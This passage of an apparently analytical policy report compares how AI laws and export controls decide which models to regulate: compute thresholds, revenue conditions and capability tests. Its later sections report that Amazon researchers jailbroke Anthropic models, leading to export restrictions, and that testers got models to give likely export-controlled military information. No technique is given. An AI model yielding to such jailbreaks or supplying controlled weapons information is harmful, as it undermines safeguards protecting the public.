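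He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. These criteria, like those in the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, concern how people use a model. They would not catch a model that someone secretly used to design a weapon.

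Newsom was right that SB 1047 would have missed a small model with one dangerous skill. Every version of the bill had this weakness, because even the performance clause measured general ability. But he wrongly presented compute and actual risk as alternatives. Under the final bill, compute and cost determined which developers had to test their models, and risk then determined whether they could release them.

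The amendments had also made the bill more vulnerable to his criticism. In April, the Chamber of Commerce had complained that a compute threshold would miss dangerous small models and that the performance clause was too vague. The June amendments replaced that clause, which would have covered smaller models as capable as the largest ones, with a cost condition.

Transformer published its defence of compute as a first filter the following month, partly in reply to Newsom. It added that regulators often have to wait until a model's release to measure other possible filters, such as its number of users or demonstrated impact. Transformer called the deleted performance clause "a bit of a fudge" but said such fudges were sometimes necessary in a fast-moving field.

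In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz agreed that Newsom had found the key question, but understood it differently, as whether to require companies to develop the most capable future models safely or to let them develop such models unsafely and step in later. Legal Dive quotes Wiener's response that companies building a powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

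### The California report's advice on scope

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Its June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, did not recommend a single trigger.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes the working group's advice at length. The group agreed with earlier researchers that no single threshold would suit every purpose. Thresholds differ in how early a developer can know whether it has crossed them, how easy they are to measure, and whether an outsider can check the result. The group pointed to the EU AI Act, which lets officials designate models that fall below its compute threshold. The group's main recommendation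 was that lawmakers provide ways to change both the numbers and the metrics.

An earlier version of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, would have had the state's attorney general redefine which developers the law covered from 2027. The committee expected that the new definition might use model capabilities. But the attorney general would have had to consider, among other things, whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, how simple the determination was, and whether others could verify it.

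Compute does well on all three qualities, and capability evaluations do badly. The bill therefore allowed a capability-based scope trigger but directed the official who could adopt one to favour the qualities that compute has. It also barred the attorney general from extending the definition to developers that were poorly funded or well behind the frontier. If such developers posed a catastrophic risk, the attorney general could only report this to the legislature and propose a solution, so covering the small, dangerous models that Newsom described would have required a new law.

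### SB 53: compute and revenue, then the company's own thresholds

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The sponsors of SB 53 were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project.

A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which Heim and Koessler had suggested leaving out. Every frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases such a model. The main duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

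A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the company must explain how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it uses those assessments to decide on safeguards. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The state does not set the capability thresholds, write the tests or require a particular response. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company breaks its own framework.

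Suppose one company promises extra security once its model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and a rival only once its model can help an expert design a new one. If both models can do the first but not the second, the law requires only the first company to add the security. Customers, journalists and legislators can at least compare the two promises. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause.

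The version that reached the Assembly committee in July 2025 required companies to describe their tests and safeguards, but not to include capability thresholds. The committee's amendments added the thresholds, required developers to disclose when a model exceeded them, and introduced a revenue condition of $100 million to protect start-ups. They also added outside audits from 2030 to check whether companies were following their own protocols. The final law raised the revenue condition to $500 million, dropped the audits, and removed the attorney general's power to redefine coverage. Instead, California's Department of Technology makes recommendations, and legislators decide whether to adopt them.

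A developer's revenue is a reasonable guide to whether it can afford to comply, but not to how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train one of the world's most capable models and still have only the lighter duties. The two models in the earlier examples would not be covered, because both used fewer than 10^26 operations.

### New York and Illinois

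New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million. The distillation clause was an attempt to cover small models that inherit a larger one's abilities. At the 2024 price, $5 million bought about 7 × 10^24 operations. Training a distilled model the size of the 10-billion-parameter hacking model would have cost about $84,000, so the clause would not have covered it.

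The June version prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments replaced much of the text with provisions modelled on SB 53. The main duties now depend on thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and developers must publish and follow their own frameworks instead of facing a direct ban on release. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

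Illinois enacted a law in 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by California's. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) finds that all three states' laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Bill or law | Scope trigger | Duty trigger | Who does the testing |
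|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | 10^26 operations or similar performance | Failure to rule out hazardous capabilities | Developer |
| SB 1047, final | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Unreasonable risk of critical harm, which blocks release | Developer, with a yearly outside audit of compliance |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Capability thresholds that the developer sets | Developer, which must disclose any use of outside evaluators |
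| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, or distillation costing over $5 million | Unreasonable risk of critical harm, which blocks release | Developer |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the main duties | The developer's own framework | Developer |

### Independent evaluation in Massachusetts, and the FRONTIER Act

The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision on independent evaluation, and negotiators from the two chambers are still working out a common text in conference. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 is also still a bill.

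Independent evaluation would address a weakness of the other state laws, under which the company with the most to lose from a bad result runs the test. It differs from the audits in SB 1047 and the July 2025 draft of SB 53, in which an outsider would have checked whether a company had followed the rules. Such an auditor could approve a company that had faithfully carried out a weak test.

But changing who does the testing does not by itself change the trigger. If compute decides which models the evaluator sees, the evaluator will still miss a dangerous model trained with little compute. And if a bad result creates no duty, the evaluation only produces information, as the test reports under Biden's executive order did.

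### Why evaluations ended up deciding only duties

The February 2024 version of SB 1047 used dangerous-capability evaluations to help decide who was subject to most of the bill. An evaluation could exempt a model from duties, but it could not bring in a small model that the first filter had missed. The exemption stayed in the bill for about four months. In SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, evaluations affect only what a covered company must do.

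The objections to deciding coverage by capability were mostly practical. Companies wanted to know before training a model whether the law would apply, the committees wanted clear definitions, and Wiener wanted to reassure start-ups. CoCom's members preferred a formula to benchmarks for similar reasons in 1990. But Wiener and the Assembly committee were general legislators, not export-control officials. If people without an export-control background also choose numbers that a company can calculate in advance, a compute threshold is weak evidence that its author came from the export-control tradition. This makes claim A less interesting, even where it is right about the result.

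The early drafts of SB 1047 support claim B. The bill was sponsored by a safety organisation and contained the dangerous-capability exemption. Safety-minded commentators defended the exemption, and a legislative committee removed it after industry complained. The evidence from SB 53 is less clear. The Assembly committee added the capability thresholds, citing the working group's report, but the leading companies had already been publishing such thresholds for up to two years, so the committee was putting existing company practice into law.

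Newsom's veto complicates the account of where capability tests came from, because a politician outside the safety community was asking for regulation based on actual risks. But he did not propose a test, and the guidance he praised came from the US AI Safety Institute, which had hired staff from the safety community.

Later state laws are even weaker evidence of what outsiders would have done. *Trust but Verify* was written by a group that includes two people who work at GovAI, two who have moved to Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), and Cuéllar, who has joined Anthropic. Another member of the group now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

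### Where the states got their number

The repeated use of 10^26 looks like copying. The Senate committee acknowledged that SB 1047 used the executive order's threshold, and the bill also repeats the order's unusual phrase "integer or floating-point operations". Its definition of a computing cluster uses the order's connection speed of 100 gigabits per second and capacity of 10^20 operations per second. In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly committee later noted that the bill's threshold matched SB 1047's. The committee also described 10^26 as a number of operations *per second*, the same mistake that ABC News had made, which suggests that it had not worked out the figure itself.

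When states copy the same threshold, a company can reuse the count of operations it made for one state in another, and it doesn't have to track a different threshold in each. Wiener also gave a reason for the number in 2024. It was then about ten times the compute used for the largest existing models, so it would apply testing to the next generation. That reason no longer applies, because the next generation has arrived.

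The state legislators kept the 10^26 threshold and argued over financial conditions instead. SB 1047 gained a training-cost condition of $100 million, and SB 53 went from no revenue condition to one of $100 million and then $500 million within a few months. Regulators in an established tradition would probably have revised the compute threshold. American export-control officials changed their threshold for computers seven times in under a decade, and Congress made them justify each increase.

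## Export controls applied to AI models, 2025 and 2026

The US Commerce Department has twice tried to put export controls on AI models, as well as on the chips used to train them. The first attempt, a January 2025 rule, used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The department announced the end of the rule two days before companies had to comply with it. In June 2026 it instead sent Anthropic a letter that named two models, after researchers at Amazon reportedly got around the models' safeguards. It lifted the restrictions on them after 18 days.

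### The AI Diffusion Rule and entry 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect a week before President Biden left office, although companies had until 15 May to comply. Much of it concerned how many advanced chips each country could buy. It also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, which covers goods, software and technology that may need an export licence. The entry covers the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations, including foreign models if their developers used chips subject to American rules.

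The bureau concentrated on weights because a thief who obtains them once can send copies anywhere, and can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, and officials would normally refuse one unless the weights were going to one of 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. But companies based in those places could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions, even at data centres in most other countries.

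The rule put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, whether through a chatbot or an API. It also let American and allied companies give their foreign employees access to the weights without a licence.

The bureau justified counting operations by calling training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited evidence from AI researchers that a model of a given design performs better with more compute, and pointed out that developers fix a compute budget before training. It said it would consider better measures of capability as they became available.

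The bureau gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. First, foreign companies already offered models below that level, and copies of such models were in use around the world, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Second, government experts agreed that the next generation, trained with 10^26 operations, would make it much easier to threaten national security. The Stanford study of computer exports had used similar reasoning, but it also listed particular applications and the compute each one needed, which the bureau did not do. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the bureau did not believe any existing model met the criteria.

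### Counting the compute behind the training data

The bureau used the 6ND formula and counted fine-tuning as well as the main training run. To account for distillation, it required developers to add the operations that a single other model had used to generate unpublished training data, if more than a tenth of the training operations used that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, developers had to add the operations used to train it as well.

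Suppose a company has an unpublished model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and uses it to write most of the training data for the 10-billion-parameter hacking model in the earlier examples. Training the small model takes only 1.2 × 10^23 operations, but its total under the rule would be at least:

1.5 × 10^26 + 1.2 × 10^23 ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 operations

The company would therefore have needed a licence to export the small model's weights. The EU threshold would probably not cover the same model, because developers can leave the parent model's compute out of the EU total. The American rule would still not have covered a small model trained on real code and security reports, like the one in the original example.

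### Published weights and a moving threshold

Entry 4E091 does not apply to published weights, in line with the bureau's general practice. The bureau also judged that the benefits of open models to researchers and small businesses outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because it knew of no open model above 10^26 operations. People who adapted such models could add up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations of further training, or 25 percent of the training operations if that was more, without bringing the new model under the control. For instance, a company could add 2 × 10^25 operations to a published model trained with 9 × 10^25, and the result would be exempt even though the total is above 10^26.

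The threshold for closed models could also rise. If anyone can download a powerful model, a hostile government has little reason to steal a weaker one, so the bureau wanted to exempt closed models from licensing if they were less powerful than the best open model. The new threshold would be the estimated number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open one, using the most efficient published methods. Capability would be judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". Closed models trained with fewer operations would not need a licence.

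A company could rely on guidance from the bureau or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or ask the bureau to classify its model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the threshold as rising with the open models. The bureau specified that better algorithms should not lower the threshold.

The bureau compared closed models with open ones by training operations, although it knew that closed developers had better algorithms than they published. Suppose matching the best open model would take 3 × 10^26 operations. A company that used secret methods and 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that beat the open one on every benchmark could export its weights freely. A company that used 4 × 10^26 operations to train a model worse than the open one would need a licence.

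As with the computer formula of 2006, benchmarks helped to set the limit in entry 4E091, but exporters did not have to run them. The entry included a procedure for raising the limit, unlike the old limits on computer exports, which officials had to revise repeatedly.

It is unknown how well this would have worked, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, had told officials not to enforce it, and that the department planned to publish a formal notice and a replacement. In June 2026, Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* still described entry 4E091 as unenforced.

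### The letter of 12 June 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. In the letter, Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to Bloomberg's report on its text, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

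The bureau uses an "is informed" letter like this one to tell a specific company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The letter can be confidential, and it takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a regulation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). In practice the letter itself triggers the licence requirement, so a company cannot check a numerical threshold to find out whether it will receive a letter.

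Lutnick cited two provisions. One, Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses and users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the use of Section 744.22 odd, because the restrictions applied to foreigners of every nationality and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

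Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It also had to cut off its foreign employees, some of whom might have helped fix the problem that worried the government. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to block Fable for all users from the start and knew that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down.

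### What the jailbreak showed

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's security researchers found one and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The order followed a 24-hour scramble. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but Rasser also describes it as a competitor.

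David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could enable the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, that the government had known about them before Fable's release, and that they were also present in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also said Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the danger. Six weeks later, Rasser wrote that it was still unclear what the technical details were and whether anyone else had validated the findings.

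If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, a capability threshold that applied to every company would probably have covered that model too. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. Some critics suspected a political motive. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order.

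The new information concerned the model's safeguards as much as its abilities. Transformer reports that the government feared the jailbreak would let unapproved users access Fable's hacking abilities, which suggests that the government could accept approved users having that access. Biden's executive order, by contrast, had disregarded safeguards when defining a dangerous model.

### How the restrictions ended

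On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", including major American companies and government agencies. The permission also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" in addressing the risks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong people, and that Lutnick had found the safeguards appropriate. Anthropic promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Lutnick kept the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

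The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Five senators complained in a letter that the two sides had negotiated this outcome out of public view (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). They also pointed out that OpenAI had limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration.

The senators asked what standards officials used to decide that a model was dangerous enough to restrict, how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that created unacceptable risk, and how a company could present technical evidence or appeal. They found no procedure for these export controls comparable to the one in the EU AI Act for contesting a classification, which includes deadlines and a burden of proof.

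Rasser proposes a statutory agency with a wider choice of responses. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while an acute threat would lead to an emergency review within 72 hours. Any temporary order would need independent validation and written findings within 30 days. If this system had existed in June, the government could have restricted some uses or users without switching off both models worldwide.

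### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented for the government to extend export controls to AI models and to providing access to them. When a user abroad sends Fable a prompt, the model's weights stay on the company's servers and only the answer crosses the border. The main legal question is whether this counts as an export.

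For foreigners inside the United States, the government relied on the idea of a "deemed export", which treats a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. But the bureau explained in 2016 that neither "merely seeing an item briefly" nor having potential access to it is necessarily a release. It also classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

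The government could reply that access to a model can be used to acquire its abilities. A rival can distil a model through ordinary access, and Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this probably would not persuade a court. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version a computer runs, yet the bureau does not treat releasing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

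A better defence is based on the model's outputs. Export law covers information necessary to develop, produce or use controlled items, whether a person or a machine wrote it. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, which Just Security published before the June letter, argues that a model's answers can therefore be controlled exports. The company that runs the model would be the exporter, even if a user obtained the answers with a jailbreak.

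The article describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute and an expert on arms export rules questioned models from four leading American developers about several categories of military equipment, using only straightforward questions. Every model produced information that the rules would probably control in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate.

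These results support restricting particular answers more than they support Lutnick's order, which restricted the models as a whole without identifying the controlled items that their answers would help someone make. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban might still be justified if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers, but the company and the government disagreed about whether the filters could.

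Anthropic might also have argued that export law exempts software that is already widely available. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". Legion also cited the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance.

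The government would have had a stronger legal case for controlling model weights, because they are the technology itself. But it had already abandoned 4E091, the list entry written for them. Even if that entry had been in force, it would not have justified the June order, because the 2025 rule did not restrict online access and exempted the foreign employees of American companies.

### The two triggers and claim A

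| | Entry 4E091, January 2025 | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^26 training operations, or more as open models improve | Two named models, after a reported jailbreak |
| Could a developer predict it? | Mostly, from its own training records | No |
| What needed a licence | Exporting unpublished weights | Any access by a foreign national |
| The developer's foreign employees | Exempt | Covered until 26 June for Mythos 5 |
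| Role of tests | Benchmarks of open models could raise the threshold | A contested demonstration, with no published standard |
| Practical effect | Never enforced | Both models withdrawn for all users |

The 2025 rule is consistent with the view that export-control officials, left to themselves, would have used only quantities they could count or look up. The bureau admitted that compute was only a proxy for performance, but it used benchmarks only to adjust the compute threshold. However, it did not arrive at that threshold independently, because the figure of 10^26 operations had been in circulation since 2023 and safety researchers were already recommending compute as a first filter. The rule therefore cannot show which trigger these officials would have chosen by themselves.

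The exemption for published weights and the link to the strongest open model are more likely to be the bureau's own work. Both reflect the traditional view that controlling something a buyer can easily get elsewhere is pointless. Applying this view to AI required someone to judge how capable the best open model was, so even an export-control argument for a compute threshold depended on testing.

The June letter is evidence against claim A because the government restricted two models over what someone had reportedly made them do, without using a count of operations. But like the supercomputer list of the 1980s, the letter named individual products and did not set a capability threshold. Nobody had said in advance which abilities would be too dangerous or who would measure them.

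It is also hard to tell how much the decision reflected the habits of export-control officials. Lutnick signed the letter about a day after the scramble began, cabinet members were involved, and the administration was already feuding with the company. The safety community's ideas were widely known by then. Earlier in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for giving the government the power to block models that third-party assessments found unacceptably risky.

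The Law Reform Institute's test better shows what this tradition could have produced. It started from the official list of controlled military equipment and checked whether a model would supply information that the law already restricted. An export-control office could have designed such a test without any theory of catastrophic risk from AI. But an outside organisation ran it, and the Just Security article criticised the responsible agencies for not yet issuing authoritative guidance on AI outputs.

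## Tests required by security and content officials in the United States and China

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sorts AI models by how well they can hack, ten days before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models. Rules China adopted in 2023 require chatbots and similar services to pass a test of their answers before the public can use them. Neither the order nor the Chinese rules have a compute threshold. Cybersecurity officials wrote the order, and internet regulators wrote the Chinese rules. If they arrived at their tests without help from the AI safety community, that would weaken claim B, that evaluation-based triggers came from that community.

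### How the American order works

The full text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to settle the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
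2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA, the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.
4. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
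5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure from attack.

The 30 days in the order end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

A developer does not have to ask for a determination, hand over its model or wait. It also does not have to add safeguards if its model scores highly. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models.

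The benchmark brings a model within the order's scope based on a dangerous capability, though the only consequence is an invitation. Neither the EU AI Act nor the state laws have a scope trigger of this kind. The order could cover the 10-billion-parameter hacking model from the earlier examples, which every compute threshold missed, and would leave out the 400-billion-parameter model that fails hacking tests.

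The 2026 order also mentions only cyber capabilities, whereas Biden's 2023 order defined dangerous models by their usefulness for weapons, hacking or evading human control. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not be covered if it were poor at hacking. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends adding biological, chemical and nuclear risks, as well as the ability to speed up AI research. It also recommends that the NSA test models that a company keeps for its own use, because companies often use their most capable models internally long before releasing them.

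### An unpublished framework

The order left the practical details to a voluntary framework, which officials finished at the start of August and went over with companies at the White House on 4 August. The companies there agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

People briefed on the meetings described the framework's contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it, and employees would have limited access. Officials from several agencies would take part.

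The first condition leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nolan points out that these include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The January 2025 export rule also exempted published weights, on the grounds that controlling something freely available achieves nothing. That reasoning is weaker here, because early access is meant to let flaws be found and repaired before attackers can use the model, and attackers can use an open model as soon as its developer publishes it.

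If these accounts are right, the framework might not cover the small hacking model after all. The model could be exempt if its developer published the weights, or if officials decided that "state-of-the-art" means generally capable, which would exclude specialized models. That interpretation would leave a gap similar to the one in the EU's proposed benchmark method, which measures general ability.

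The order classifies the benchmarking process, and the threshold is also classified. The framework is not classified, but an official told Axios "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covers, among other things.

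### One agency sets and applies the standard

The order is unclear about the NSA's role. It tells the agencies to "determine the threshold" and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, which could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model exceeds it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, and objects that nobody outside the NSA could then catch the agency's mistakes.

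The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The assessors would probably catch some technical errors, but they would be working for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

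In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) concedes that secrecy has a purpose, since a public benchmark might show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. But regulators of drugs and vehicles publish their criteria and keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The order does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress. Smaller developers and researchers can't find out where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently.

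Officials in the American programme for chemical sites also kept much of their method secret, but a company could at least look up whether it had to report.

The sharpest dispute is over whether the scheme is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is not, because the export restrictions on Anthropic showed other companies what could happen if they refused. OpenAI attributed its limited release of GPT-5.6 to a government request, and in July the administration approved a broad launch. The argument that companies were under pressure is persuasive, but the pressure came from export law and private requests, before the benchmark was finished.

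### Mythos and the drafting of the order

The order was a response to particular models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 Cyber, which had similar abilities, to a small group first. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives about what Mythos might do to banks.

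Officials considered stronger measures. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Gary Marcus had made the same comparison in the Senate three years earlier. Drug approval depends on tests of the product, so Hassett's suggestion is some evidence that officials outside the safety community would think of more than counting inputs.

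The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director began working with AI companies on the order in late April. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), summarising a report by *Politico*, says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave feedback and said what wording they would not accept. The office asked industry representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements. The draft did not go through the usual review by other agencies.

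Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May but pulled out. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly warned him that a voluntary review might later become mandatory and could slow American companies in competing with China. The leaked draft in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* is nearly identical to the version Trump signed on 2 June, except that the draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access instead of 30.

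The shorter period can reduce the number of models under review at once. An article in Lawfare cites Neil Chilson's observation that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every review lasted the full period, the government would be reviewing about six models at once under a 90-day limit and about two under a 30-day limit. But a shorter review also gives testers less time to find out what a model can do. The IAPS researchers warn that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

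### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The federal government began testing unreleased models well before Mythos. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after President Biden's order, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Its first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had founded the Alignment Research Center, whose ARC Evals team ran early tests of GPT-4 and Claude.

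In 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CSIS therefore sees the new order as largely extending existing practice to more federal agencies.

But the order does not mention CAISI and requires only consultation with the Commerce Department through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the centre. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that CAISI had to take down its announcement of the May agreements while the White House worked on the order. Hickok adds that news emerged within days of the signing that the administration had asked the centre to stop publishing its model assessments.

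The administration therefore kept the practice of testing models before release and gave the leading role to an intelligence agency. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as defending against cyberattacks. It also compares the treatment of covered models to the Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on dual-use goods. Both involve government oversight of technology with civilian and military uses, but the Wassenaar countries chose a formula for computers, while this order relies on a test.

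### How much the order owes to safety researchers

The strongest evidence of the community's influence is the practice the order extends, testing models for hacking ability before release. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended this in 2023, companies had adopted the idea in their safety policies, and a government institute with a prominent safety researcher on its staff had arranged to do such tests. Anthropic, whose policy called for tests of dangerous capabilities, announced the results that alarmed officials and later commented on the draft. The term "frontier model" had also entered policy largely through papers such as *Frontier AI Regulation*.

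IAPS, which grew out of a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, says the order advances several recommendations from its memo *After Mythos*. This overlap does not show that the order's drafters used the memo.

Other evidence suggests that security officials could have devised a hacking test on their own. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a contest in which seven computer systems had to find flaws in software, exploit them and repair their own copies without human help. The contest triggered no legal duty and the systems were not language models, but it tested automated hacking years before ARC Evals existed. Security professionals had also long tested human hackers' skills in "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AI companies later used such exercises to test their models.

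The order's choice of capabilities is further evidence of this. It covers hacking, which the NSA already understood and cared about, but not self-replication or deception, which were much more distinctive concerns of the safety community. Opponents of the order also treated that community as a rival. In the headline of *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Axios attributes the delay in May to critics of "doomers", a dismissive name for people who fear an AI catastrophe.

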